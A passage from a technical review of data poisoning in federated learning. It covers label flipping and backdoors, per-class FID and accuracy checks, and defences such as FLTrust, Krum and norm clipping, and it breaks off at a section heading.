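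β is also supposed to determine both divergences, whatever mix of clients and weights produced it. At β = 0.5, however, the target deviation is 38.40 with ten clients at fivefold weight and 82.09 with 50 clients at ordinary weight. The correction for extra weight described earlier explains little of this, since with 62 classes it only lowers β from 0.50 to about 0.49. The two versions agree better if one groups them by the number of malicious clients: 41.11 and 39.89 with 25 clients, 79.82 and 82.09 with 50. The theory gives no reason for this.

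The size of the numbers is also a problem. If a share β of the generated target class comes from the source class, any source image is at most 1/β times as probable among real source images as in the generated class. The source divergence then cannot exceed ln(1/β), which is 1.1 at β = 0.333, but the value in the table is 201.30. The clean divergence of 221 means that some images are at least e²²¹ times as probable among 3s as among 2s. The proofs allow any finite ratio, but with one this large their expansions would be accurate only for β below about e⁻²²¹, far smaller than in any attack here.

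More likely, the estimates are not on the scale of the true divergence. With 1,000 features, for example, neighbours that are 22% further away give an estimate of 1,000 × ln 1.22 ≈ 199. Multiplying by the number of features is right only if the images vary in every direction of the feature space, and images rarely do. At best, the estimates rank generators by how closely their output resembles the real classes.

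The datasets also agree more closely than three separate experiments normally would. At ordinary weight, each CIFAR-10 divergence is 1.36 to 1.43 times the corresponding FEMNIST divergence, and the same irregular dips occur at the same client counts. The three datasets' FID scores also follow nearly the same curve after rescaling. Shah and Ghosh attribute the different scales to how much each dataset's images vary, but that does not explain why the irregularities coincide. It seems safer to count the three datasets as one result.

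### Other evidence for the gap

The gap between aggregate and per-class FID holds despite these objections, because it does not depend on the KL estimates, and experiments outside federated learning have also found it.

In *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, Na, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, on CIFAR-10. When they changed 40% of the labels to random other classes, aggregate FID rose from 1.92 to 2.07, while the average per-class FID rose from 10.23 to 30.45. A training method that corrects for wrong labels lowered the per-class average to 15.92 but raised aggregate FID to 2.43, so an operator who judged by aggregate FID alone would have rejected it.

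In *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020) scored several GANs on CIFAR-10. Two had similar aggregate FIDs, 4.31 and 4.46, but their average per-class FIDs were 7.14 and 17.07. According to a classifier, the first produced the requested class 70% of the time and the second 11% of the time, which is about chance. Twenty people also rated how well the images fitted their class on a scale from 1 to 10, and they gave the first model 7.0 and the second 2.5.

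The errors in both studies affected many classes. A targeted attack on a single class affects aggregate FID even less, and it changes only one of the per-class scores.

### Watching every class

Shah and Ghosh accept that a defender who knew the target class could detect the attack from that class's FID. But the attacker can choose any source and target, and Shah and Ghosh argue that noise would overwhelm the signal if a defender had to monitor all C(C − 1) ordered pairs of classes. They do not measure this noise.

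The operator needs only one FID per label. If a client relabels 3s as 2s, the generator's output for "2" changes, and the same is true if it relabels 5s as 2s, so the FID for "2" covers every possible source class. FEMNIST has 62 classes and therefore requires 62 scores, rather than the 3,782 needed to score each source-target pair separately.

With 62 scores, the operator still has to guard against false alarms. If the FID of an honestly trained class varies around a known level with normally distributed noise, the operator can keep the probability of any false alarm at 1% by allowing each class a probability of 0.01/62 = 0.00016. That puts the alarm threshold about 3.6 standard deviations above the usual level. The 49% rise on FEMNIST with five malicious clients exceeds this threshold if the standard deviation is below about 14% of the clean score (49/3.6).

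With noise at exactly 14%, the operator would catch the attack only half the time. To catch it nine times in ten, the noise would have to be about 10%. Scanning all 3,782 pairs would raise the threshold to about 4.6 standard deviations and lower the tolerable noise only from 14% to 11%, so the number of comparisons is a weak reason to give up on per-class monitoring.

The assumption of a known level is more doubtful. An operator could take the level from earlier rounds, but Shah and Ghosh's malicious clients take part from the start, so there is no clean period. The operator could also compare the classes with one another, but Benny and colleagues found that the per-class scores of BigGAN, a large image generator, differ considerably across the classes of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. A FID of 47.2 for the 2s could just mean that 2s are hard to draw. In this comparison, the noise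 includes all natural differences between classes, so there is less reason to expect it to stay below 14%.

### Checks for each class and the data they need

A per-class FID also requires real images with trustworthy labels, which a federated server often lacks. The main options differ in what the operator has to hold:

| Check | What the operator compares | Clean data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intra FID | Real and generated images of one class | Many labelled images of every class |
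| Conditional FID | Averages and spreads of all classes, in two summary scores | The same |
| GAN-test | Requested labels with a classifier's answers on generated images | A classifier trained on correct labels |
| GAN-train | True labels with the answers of a classifier trained on generated images | A labelled test set |

For intra FID, Benny and colleagues used 1,000 real images per class on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Doing the same for FEMNIST would require 62,000 labelled characters. Even 1,000 images are few for a covariance matrix of 2,048 features, since they leave at least 1,049 directions in which the matrix shows no variation. Benny and colleagues found that small samples can make the results very unstable, so as a compromise they computed the score on a small random selection of features and averaged it over 100 selections.

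Small samples also bias FID upwards. Borji reports that avoiding this usually takes more than 50,000 images, and that the bias depends on the generator as well as the sample size. Kaneko and colleagues did not compute intra FID for the CIFAR-100 dataset because they considered its 500 clean images per class too few. Na and colleagues did compute it, and obtained an average intra FID of 66.97 for a model trained on clean labels, compared with an aggregate FID of 2.51. Much of that difference is probably bias. An operator should therefore compare per-class scores only with other scores from equally large samples, and never with aggregate FID.

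Benny and colleagues' conditional FID has two parts. The within-class part is the mean of the per-class FIDs. The between-class part applies the FID formula to the class averages, so it measures whether the classes as a group lie where they should. Their sum is at least the aggregate FID. As Benny and colleagues shuffled the labels of more MNIST images, aggregate FID stayed constant but both parts rose.

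But if only one class is poisoned, averaging over classes dilutes the effect again. On FEMNIST with five malicious clients, the target-class FID rises by 15.5 points. If the other 61 classes stay the same, the mean rises by only 0.25, hardly more than the 0.2 rise in aggregate FID. Benny and colleagues also recommend looking at each class before averaging, which is the part that helps against targeted poisoning.

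GAN-test uses a classifier, as in the earlier cat-versus-dog example, and needs no reference images once that classifier is trained. At 100 images per label, testing all 62 FEMNIST labels takes 6,200 images, which the server can generate itself. The classifier's predictions also identify the source class. In one of Kaneko and colleagues' tests with swapped cat and dog labels, a conditional GAN given the label "cat" produced 36% cats and 56% dogs.

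Attacks are harder to detect in generated photographs than in generated characters. Benny and colleagues compared two GANs on CIFAR-10, and even the better one produced images that the classifier assigned to the wrong class 30% of the time, so a weak attack would be difficult to tell from ordinary failure. Per-class scores also depend on how the classifier was trained. Kaneko and colleagues did not run GAN-test on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs from shopping websites with about 38% wrong labels, because noisy data tend to mislead a classifier trained on them. If the same clients trained the classifier, malicious ones could train it to label 3s as 2s, and it would then count the poisoned output as correct.

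For GAN-train, the operator trains a classifier on generated images and tests it on real ones. Na and colleagues also used this score, which fell from 77.74% to 47.21% with 40% random labels. GAN-train needs fewer clean images than intra FID because it estimates no covariances, but Benny and colleagues point out that training a new classifier for every evaluation is laborious. The operator would again need per-class results to find a single poisoned class.

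### When each feature stays as common as before

Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, studied an attack that changes which features appear together, whereas label flipping changes what a generator produces for one label. Their attacker manipulates a shared dataset, not a federated client's, without changing how common each feature is overall. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, they made high cheekbones more frequent among men and less frequent among women. They trained ten clean and ten poisoned generators for each test, which gives a measure of random variation that Shah and Ghosh's tables lack.

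With one type of GAN, the correlation between the two features in the generated faces rose from −0.135 to 0.440. The share of men and the share of people with high cheekbones did not differ significantly between clean and poisoned generators, so an operator who checked one feature at a time would have missed the attack.

Mohus and colleagues also call the FID scores nearly identical, but their significance tests only partly support this. With the GAN, the poisoned generators had significantly higher FIDs in both tests on faces (p < 0.001 and p = 0.038). With a diffusion model, neither test found a significant difference. They also compared each generator with its own training data, so the poisoned generators' FIDs measure distance from poisoned images. The distance from clean images could be larger. Mohus and colleagues reply that a real operator would have no set of clean generators for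 comparison. This is a fair point, and it applies equally to Shah and Ghosh's clean FID of 28.4.

Here a monitor has to examine pairs of features. CelebA has 40 labelled features, which form 780 pairs, and a 1% overall false-alarm rate would put the threshold at about 4.2 standard deviations. Mohus and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a detector that computes the association between every pair of labelled features in the training data and flags the most extreme ones. A federated server cannot examine the training data, but it could run classifiers on generated images, as Mohus and colleagues did to measure the effect. Either approach covers only labelled features, and an attacker may choose others. Mohus and colleagues also warn that some associations in honest data may be stronger than a planted one.

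## A sketch classifier: how far overall accuracy reveals a flipped class

Aggregate FID does not use labels, but overall accuracy compares every prediction with its label, so a flipped class always lowers a classifier's accuracy if the test set contains that class. The drop may still be too small to notice. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) measured it in *Federated Art Chase* for a model that recognises simple drawings.

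Perifanis and Pavlidis used data from Quick, Draw!, a collection of sketches that people drew in an online game. They used ten classes, including circles, donuts, stars and clouds. They first trained an image-recognition network on 40,000 sketches in one place, and it reached 97.5% accuracy on a test set. Ten simulated clients then continued the training by FedAvg for 50 rounds. For the clients, they chose sketches on which the first model had a high loss, so that further training could still improve it. Each client had between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches in its own mix of classes, and 39% of one client's sketches were smiley faces. The clients trained only the output layer, which turns the features of a sketch into a score for each class and holds 12,810 of the network's 970,762 parameters.

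Malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. After each round, Perifanis and Pavlidis tested the global model on 5,000 correctly labelled sketches, 500 from each class. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of the 500 circles that the model classified as donuts.

### What one class can cost

Because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the per-class recalls, a change in only one class gives

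accuracy loss = share of the class in the test set × added error rate in that class

Circles make up 10% of the test set. In one run, malicious clients relabelled 64.3% of the circles in the training data, and the ASR rose from 0.6% without an attack to 12.6%. The added error rate is 12.0 points, so the formula predicts an accuracy loss of 1.20 points. Accuracy fell from 97.62% to 96.48%, a loss of 1.14 points. When the clients relabelled every circle, the ASR was 97.8% and accuracy fell to 87.92%, a loss of 9.70 points compared with the predicted 9.72.

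With ten equally common classes, errors in one class can lower overall accuracy by at most 10 points. *Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (2026) reports a far larger drop on CIFAR-10, from 69.7% to 31.1%, when eight of ten clients had wrong labels on 60% of their samples. Accuracy must have fallen in at least four classes. Overall accuracy is a good way to detect damage that widespread.

The formula ignores gains in other classes, which can hide part of the loss. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) relabelled dogs as cats in CIFAR-10. With 40% of the clients malicious, recall for dogs fell from about 69% to zero, which by the formula should have lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. Accuracy fell by only 3.9 points, from 78.3% to 74.4%. Better recall for cats probably explains most of the difference, because a model that predicts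 "cat" more often also classifies more real cats correctly. In a milder attack, recall for dogs fell by 6.1 points and recall for cats rose by 3.0, while recall for the other eight classes rose by a combined 0.2. The sketch classifier had little room for such gains because it already made few mistakes.

The same 12-point error costs much less in a smaller class:

| Affected group | Accuracy loss | Extra errors in 5,000 images |
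|---|---|---|
| One class in 10 | 1.2 points | 60 |
| One class in 62, as in FEMNIST | 0.19 points | 10 |
| A subgroup with 0.1% of the data | 0.012 points | 0.6 |

The subgroup might be circles drawn in some unusual style. A test set of 5,000 images would contain about five of them, so the attack would cause the model to misclassify less than one extra image on average.

### Why half the clients achieved nothing

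Perifanis and Pavlidis picked the malicious clients at random for each run, and the damage did not grow with their number:

| Malicious clients | Share of FedAvg weight | Share of circles relabelled | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 97.62% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.64% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.48% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.68% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 87.92% |

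Five malicious clients with half the total weight had no measurable effect, because they happened to hold only 296 of the 1,381 circles. Malicious clients labelled their other sketches correctly, so most of the five clients' weight supported normal behaviour. In the run with three malicious clients, they held 888 circles and did real damage.

As Perifanis and Pavlidis explain, FedAvg in this setting comes close to minimising the loss over all clients' data combined. For sketches that look alike, that loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the label frequencies. If 21.4% of the circles are labelled "donut", the model should give a typical circle about a 79% probability of "circle" and 21% of "donut". A classifier answers with the more probable label, which stays "circle" as long as most circles are labelled correctly. The image generator in the earlier sections instead samples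 from the distribution it has learned, so the relabelled minority appears in its output in proportion to its share of the data.

The comparison with a vote is only rough. With 64.3% of the circles relabelled, a vote would have labelled nearly all of them "donut", but only 12.6% flipped. The model had already learned from about 4,000 correctly labelled circles before the federated rounds began, and the ASR was still rising slowly at the end, from 11.8% in round 40. The experiment has no run between 21.4% and 64.3%, so it does not show what share of relabelled circles is enough to cause damage.

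Other classifiers can lose recall when a much smaller share of the targeted class is relabelled. Tolpegin and colleagues divided their data evenly, so the share of relabelled dogs was the same as the share of malicious clients. Recall for dogs fell by 8 points with 10% of the clients malicious and by 25 points with 20%. Their classifier was less accurate to begin with, so more photographs probably lay near the boundary between two classes. Their server also used only five of the 50 clients in each round, so malicious clients could by chance make up a large part of the five. Final recall for dogs averaged 57.5% when the last round included a malicious client and 73.1% when it did not.

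An operator therefore can't judge the danger from the number of suspicious clients alone. They would also need to know how much of each class's data those clients hold, information a federated server usually doesn't have.

### A backdoor that costs half a point

In a second attack on the sketch classifier, malicious clients added a small white pattern to a fifth of their training sketches and labelled these as donuts. The ASR is now the share of the 4,500 test sketches of other classes that the model classified as donuts when the pattern was added. With five malicious clients, the ASR was 31.3%, and accuracy on ordinary sketches fell by 0.54 points, from 97.64% to 97.10%. With all ten clients malicious, the ASR was 54.7%, and accuracy on ordinary sketches fell by 0.80 points.

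No sketch in the ordinary test set carries the pattern, so the share of affected inputs is zero and the formula predicts no loss of accuracy. The half point that was lost came from a side effect on sketches without the pattern. If the model had made the same errors on ordinary sketches, accuracy would have dropped by about 28 points.

Overall accuracy can even improve during a targeted attack. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) tested a backdoor on handwritten digits that reached an ASR of 100% while the overall error rate fell from 4% to 2%. They suspect that the attackers' extra training samples helped the model generalise.

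The five malicious clients that failed to flip the circles succeeded with the backdoor. No honest client had correctly labeled sketches with the pattern, so no honest examples offset the poisoned ones.

### Sampling error and ordinary variation

A drop in accuracy can also be chance, because a test set is only a sample. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) gives the usual standard error for an accuracy p measured on n items:

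SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 97.62% on 5,000 sketches has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. If an operator compares two models on separate test sets, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), about 0.3 points here. By convention, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

The table compares each drop with this error and with the variation in an attack-free run, where accuracy stayed between 97.60% and 97.74% for all 50 rounds.

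| Change | Drop in points | Drop in standard errors | Drop relative to the clean range of 0.14 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All circles relabelled | 9.70 | 19 | 69 times |
| 64.3% of circles relabelled | 1.14 | 3.4 | 8 times |
| Backdoor, five malicious clients | 0.54 | 1.7 | 4 times |
| 12-point error in one of 62 classes | 0.19 | 0.6 | 1.4 times |

With separate test sets, the operator would need about 97,000 images per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in the last row. A check of the affected class alone would need only about 80 images of that class per model, because the 12 points are then undiluted. (This assumes that the operator knows which class to check.)

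An operator can remove much of the error by testing both models on the same images. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that this works because an image that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard method is McNemar's test, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models. The test uses only the images whose result changed. If b images went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the drop in accuracy is (b − c)/√(b + c) standard errors.

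The flip with 64.3% of the circles produced 57 more errors than the clean run. That difference is 7.5 standard errors if no sketch went from wrong to right, or 5.8 if 20 did and 77 went from right to wrong. The backdoor's 27 extra errors would be 5.2 standard errors with no such corrections and 3.3 with 20. Perifanis and Pavlidis report only the totals, so the true values could be lower.

However, honest training also changes a model, so a significant difference in accuracy does not by itself indicate an attack. The range of accuracy across rounds of an attack-free run is a better guide to what is unusual. This range can be narrower than the sampling formula suggests because the test images stay the same from round to round. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes a similar effect between separate training runs. Across 60,000 runs on CIFAR-10,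 the formula overestimated the variance of test accuracy by a factor of about 2.5.

By this measure the flipped circles stand out clearly, the backdoor is visible, and the flip in one of 62 classes is borderline. Most federations would probably be noisier than this one, where the sketch classifier was almost fully trained when the clients began, they could adjust only its output layer, and all ten took part in every round. Unlike Shah and Ghosh's generators, the classifier also gave the operator a trustworthy baseline, its accuracy of 97.66% before any client had contributed.

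Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each configuration only once, with a fixed random seed, so their results don't show how much the ASR or the accuracy would vary between repetitions. They also disclose that they rebuilt the test set with a different random seed, so 79.8% of its sketches had been in the first model's training data. The runs are still comparable because they all used the same 5,000 sketches. But the first model had trained on 403 of the 500 test circles with their correct labels, which may have made them harder to flip. The attack's effect on new circles might have been larger than the measured 12.6%.

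The test sketches were also easier than the clients' own, on which the first model was only 90.3% accurate. An operator who monitors a model with leftover training data may get a steady score that understates the harm to users.

### Mean loss

Mean loss dilutes a change in one class in the same way as accuracy. It is the average of the per-class losses, weighted by how common each class is, so

rise in mean loss = share of the class × rise in the average loss of that class

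Accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, while loss gives more weight to confident errors. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct label. A near miss with p = 0.45 has a loss of 0.8, and a confident error with p = 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. One circle in Perifanis and Pavlidis's data had a loss of 12.9 because the first model gave "donut" a probability of almost 1. In a test set of 5,000 with their mean loss of 0.0925, that sketch would account for nearly 3% of the total loss.

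How much the mean loss rises after a flip therefore depends on the model's confidence. Suppose the model mislabels 60 of the 500 circles as donuts, having previously given each of them a probability of 0.95 for "circle". If that probability drops to 0.01, the mean loss rises by 0.055, or about 59%. If it drops only to 0.45, the mean loss rises by 0.009, or about 10%. Accuracy falls by 1.2 points in both cases. If the class were one of 62, mislabeling 12% of it would raise the mean loss by only 0.009, even with the drop to 0.01.

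Loss can also change before any answer does. When 21.4% of the circles were mislabeled, the model's confidence on circles should have fallen even though it still classified them correctly. Perifanis and Pavlidis recorded accuracy and ASR in the poisoned runs but not loss, so this remains a prediction.

The same sensitivity can cause false alarms. In the attack-free run, the loss on the clients' validation sketches rose 7%, from 0.409 in round 10 to 0.436 in round 50, although accuracy did not fall. Perifanis and Pavlidis think the model was growing more confident in a few wrong answers.

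### FLTrust: comparing clients with clean data

Perifanis and Pavlidis also tested a defence, FLTrust, that Cao and colleagues had proposed. It requires a small set of correctly labelled examples on the server, called the root set. In every round the server trains a copy of the global model on the root set, just as a client would, and obtains its own update g₀. It then handles each client's update gᵢ in three steps:

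1. It computes a trust score, max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)). The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions.
2. It rescales gᵢ to the length of g₀, so that no client gains influence by sending a large update.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Take a model with two parameters and a server update of (3, 4), which has length 5:

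| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| B | (10, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | (5, 0) |
| C | (−3, 1) | −0.32 | 0 | not used |

The global model moves by (0.96 × (4, 3) + 0.60 × (5, 0))/1.56 = (4.38, 1.85). Client B's update was twice as long as A's, but B gets only 38% of the weight.

For the sketch classifier, the root set had 100 sketches of each class from the earlier training data. The table shows the results after 50 rounds:

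| Attack | Malicious clients | ASR, FedAvg | ASR, FLTrust | Malicious weight, FedAvg | Malicious weight, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 3 | 12.6% | 0.8% | 34.3% | 19.0% |
| Label flipping | 10 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Backdoor | 3 | 21.9% | 1.8% | 34.3% | 18.2% |
| Backdoor | 5 | 31.3% | 4.0% | 50.1% | 26.6% |
| Backdoor | 10 | 54.7% | 50.2% | 100% | 100% |

Without an attack, FLTrust's accuracy was within 0.04 points of FedAvg's, and a run took about 6% longer. The label-flipping result is encouraging but rests on one run, because the only malicious minority that did any damage under FedAvg was the group of three clients. With five malicious clients, the backdoor was still growing slowly, from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50, so FLTrust delayed it but may not have stopped it.

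FLTrust never excluded a client, because every client had a positive trust score in every round. Average scores were between 0.38 and 0.43 for honest clients and between 0.16 and 0.29 for malicious ones. Most of a malicious client's data were clean, so its update still pointed in broadly the same direction as the server's. FLTrust thus reduced the harm without identifying the malicious clients. The averages don't show whether any honest client with an unusual mix of classes scored lower than a malicious one.

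The ASR fell by much more than the malicious clients' weight. Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute part of this drop to the rescaling, which they did not test separately. For label flipping, the lower weight may be enough to explain the drop. If a client's influence is proportional to its weight, FLTrust reduced the effective share of relabelled circles from 64% to roughly 45%, so "donut" was no longer the majority label for circles.

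When all the clients are malicious, FLTrust has no honest updates to weight more heavily. It divides by the sum of the trust scores, so a low score matters only if other clients have higher ones. The average score was 0.23 when all ten clients flipped their circles, compared with 0.38 in the clean run. An operator who had recorded the clean average might have noticed the drop, but FLTrust does not use it.

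Cao and colleagues' own experiments are less informative about a single flipped class, because their label-flipping clients relabelled every class, or nearly every one, and the team judged the result by overall error. They also tested backdoors on six datasets with 20% of the clients malicious, and FLTrust kept the attack success rate at 3% or below on all six.

### What the root set has to look like

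FLTrust needs each client's separate update, so it does not work with ordinary secure aggregation. It also needs clean labelled data, though Cao and colleagues found 100 examples sufficient. So few examples can't replace training on the clients' data. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a related defence. In that paper, a model trained on 1,500 trusted images alone reached 61% accuracy. Federated training with the same images as a reference reached 91%, even though 60% of the clients were malicious.

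A root set can also serve as a test set. With 100 circles, the operator could count how many the model classifies as donuts. At an ASR of 12.6%, the count would be about 13, compared with one or none before the attack.

The root set's mix of classes matters more than its size. Perifanis and Pavlidis acknowledge that their root set came from the same source as their test set, which favours the defence. Cao and colleagues deliberately took too many root examples from one class. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust's error rate under label flipping was 18% with a balanced root set and 20% when one class made up 40% of it. When one class made up 80%, the error rate was 90%, no better than guessing, with or without an attack.

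FLTrust worked with uneven data in both Cao and colleagues' experiments and the sketch study. *FoggyTrust* (2026) therefore somewhat overstates the problem when it argues that FLTrust relies on clients having similar data because an honest client whose data differ from the root set will look untrustworthy. But the risk does grow as clients' data differ more. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) tested another trust-based defence and found that it accepted fewer honest clients when their class mixes became more uneven. The acceptance rates do not show which honest clients the defence rejected, so these may have been mainly the clients with rare classes.

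## A clothing classifier: checking the size and distance of updates

FLTrust needs clean training data to compute its reference update. A server without such data can still compare the clients' updates with one another, or apply each update and test the resulting model. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018), an early study of targeted poisoning, defined one check of each kind and tried both on a classifier of clothing images.

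For the accuracy check, the server adds a single client's update to the global model and measures the resulting model's accuracy on a validation set, which is labelled examples kept for testing. It compares this with the accuracy of a model built from all the other clients' updates. If the model with the single client's update is less accurate by more than a chosen tolerance, the server flags that client.

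For the distance check, the server treats each update as a point with one coordinate per parameter. It measures the distance from one client's update to every other and notes the smallest and largest. Suppose the other clients' updates are between 1.0 and 1.4 apart. The server finds the gap between the client's largest distance and 1.0, and the gap between its smallest distance and 1.4. The larger gap is the client's score, and the server flags the client if that score exceeds a limit. A client at distances of 1.1 to 1.5 has gaps of 0.5 and 0.3, so it scores 0.5. A client at distances of 3.0 to 3.3 scores 2.3.

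Both checks need a threshold and access to each client's update. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that a strict threshold would flag honest clients, whose updates also vary.

### One sandal in 10,000 images

The clothing images came from Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes in ten classes, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Ten clients took part in every round, and one was malicious. It aimed to make the global model classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. Each client had only a tenth of the weight in the average, so the malicious client sent an enlarged update. After the third round, the global model gave the wrong answer with high confidence but still had good accuracy on the validation data.

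Overall accuracy cannot reveal such a change. One extra error in 10,000 test images lowers it by 0.01 percentage points, while an accuracy of 91% on that many images has a standard error of 0.29 points. Recall per class hardly helps, since one error among 1,000 test sandals lowers it by 0.1 points. If the picture is not in the test set, both scores can stay the same.

Yet both checks caught the attack in every round. The malicious client had trained its model only to give one wrong answer, so that model did badly on ordinary clothing, with accuracy always more than 10 points below the global model's. The malicious client's distances to the other clients also shrank from round to round, while the honest clients' distances stayed roughly constant.

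The accuracy check succeeded because the client's update damaged the other classes too. Bhagoji and colleagues set the tolerance at 10 points. An update that made the model misclassify every sandal and nothing else would lower accuracy by at most 10 points, so it would pass. Malicious updates were also easier to detect in this experiment because all clients drew their data from the same distribution. Even so, an attack that Bhagoji and colleagues adapted to the two checks escaped detection in almost all rounds.

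They also tried wrong labels alone. The malicious client added 1,000 copies of the sandal, labelled "sneaker", to its training data and sent an update of normal size, but the global model's answer didn't change. When several clients relabel a whole class, as in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, wrong labels are enough without enlarging any update.

### Why size says little about labels

The effect of a label on the size of an update is easiest to calculate for a classifier's output layer. Let h be the list of features that the layer receives for one picture, and p the list of probabilities that the model gives to the C classes. Let e_y be a list with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the output layer's weights, which determines how training adjusts them, is

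(p − e_y)hᵀ

In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) derive this result one class at a time. Each class has its own row of weights, and the gradient for that row is h multiplied by the class's entry in the error vector p − e_y. The size of the whole gradient is ‖p − e_y‖ · ‖h‖, so the label affects it only through the length of the error vector.

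At the start of training, a model typically gives every class about the same probability, 1/C. The error vector then has one entry of 1/C − 1 and C − 1 entries of 1/C, so

‖p − e_y‖² = (1 − 1/C)² + (C − 1)/C² = 1 − 1/C

With ten classes, the length is √0.9 ≈ 0.95 whichever label the picture has, so relabelling changes which row of weights training strengthens but not the size of the gradient.

Later the model has learned the classes, and the label matters more. Take a model with only three classes that sees a sandal and gives "sandal" a probability of 0.96, "sneaker" 0.03 and "boot" 0.01:

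| Label on the sandal | Error vector | Length |
|---|---|---|
| "sandal" | (−0.04, 0.03, 0.01) | 0.05 |
| "sneaker" | (0.96, −0.97, 0.01) | 1.36 |

The wrong label makes the gradient 27 times as large. As the model grows more certain of the correct label, the gradient's length approaches zero with the correct label and √2, or about 1.41, with the wrong one.

However, a client's training averages over all its pictures, most of which may be clean, so the server does not receive gradients for single pictures. If ten of a client's 1,000 pictures have the wrong label, they contribute at most 10 × 1.36/1,000 = 0.014 to the average, in units of ‖h‖. The other 990 can contribute up to 0.050 if their small errors point the same way. With 100 wrong labels, the mislabeled pictures can contribute up to 0.136 and the rest up to 0.046, so a client that relabels all of one class out of ten could still stand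 out in the output layer late in training.

Even then, a large gradient shows only that the label and the model disagree. Suppose an honest client has a sneaker that looks like a sandal, and the model gives it the same three probabilities as before. The correct label, "sneaker", produces the same error vector, (0.96, −0.97, 0.01). This measure therefore can't distinguish a client with many unusual shoes from one with wrong labels.

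The output layer is also a small part of most networks. Jebreel and colleagues had one client train ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, twice on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, first with correct labels and then after relabelling its cats as dogs.

| Part of the update | Size, correct labels | Size, flipped labels | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
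| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69.19° |

The flip made the output layer's part of the update 37% larger and changed its direction by 69 degrees, but the update as a whole barely changed. In *FL-Defender*, Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer (2022) say this masking happens because early layers learn features that all classes share and because most parameters in a large network are redundant.

The table may exaggerate the effect. If its sizes are right, a typical parameter outside the output layer changed about 100 times as much as one inside it. This may be because the whole update includes running statistics, which many image networks store beside their trained weights and which depend little on the labels. If so, a server that left these statistics out would see a larger difference.

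The size of the network and the spread of data across clients also affect how well malicious updates can be told from honest ones. Jebreel and colleagues also trained a digit classifier with only 22,000 parameters, with 30 malicious clients out of 100. Honest and malicious updates formed clearly separate groups when all clients had the same mix of digits, but were harder to tell apart when the mixes were uneven. For ResNet18 with uneven mixes, even the output layer as a whole no longer separated them well, although detectors that examine it class by class have more signal to use.

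### Rules based on size and distance

Many defences build size or distance into the way the server combines updates. A model with one parameter is enough to show how they work. Suppose five clients with equal weight send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 5.0:

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all updates | 1.94 |
| Krum | Keeps the one update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours | 1.10 |
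| Median | Takes the middle value for each parameter | 1.20 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest | 1.23 |
| Norm clipping | Shrinks every update above a size limit (here 1.5) to that limit, then averages | 1.24 |
| Clustering | Sorts similar updates into groups and averages the largest group | 1.18 |

To use Krum, the operator must assume a number f of malicious clients. Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients, and keeps the update with the lowest score. With f = 1, the example uses two neighbours. The update of 1.1 scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and the update of 5.0 scores 27.4. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of keeping one.

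Clustering defences differ in what they compare. Auror identifies individual parameters whose values fall into two distinct groups, then clusters the clients by those parameters. FLAME clusters updates by the angles between them, clips the accepted updates to the median size and adds random noise.

Every rule in the table improves on the mean if the fifth client is malicious, but if that client is honest and has unusual data, every rule discards or weakens what the client has learned. None of the rules would treat an update of 1.3 as an outlier, even if it came from a client with flipped labels.

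For label poisoning, the plain mean may even be the better choice. A client that relabels its data but otherwise trains as instructed can do only limited damage, because the error vector is never longer than √2, whatever the label. Krum and similar rules guard against clients that send arbitrary numbers. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the clients' data differ enough, the mean has a smaller guaranteed error than trimmed mean and other leading rules. It also proves that no rule can improve on the mean by more than a constant factor. But these guarantees concern the average loss over the honest clients, which can stay low while the model fails on one class.

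### A benchmark of 17 defences

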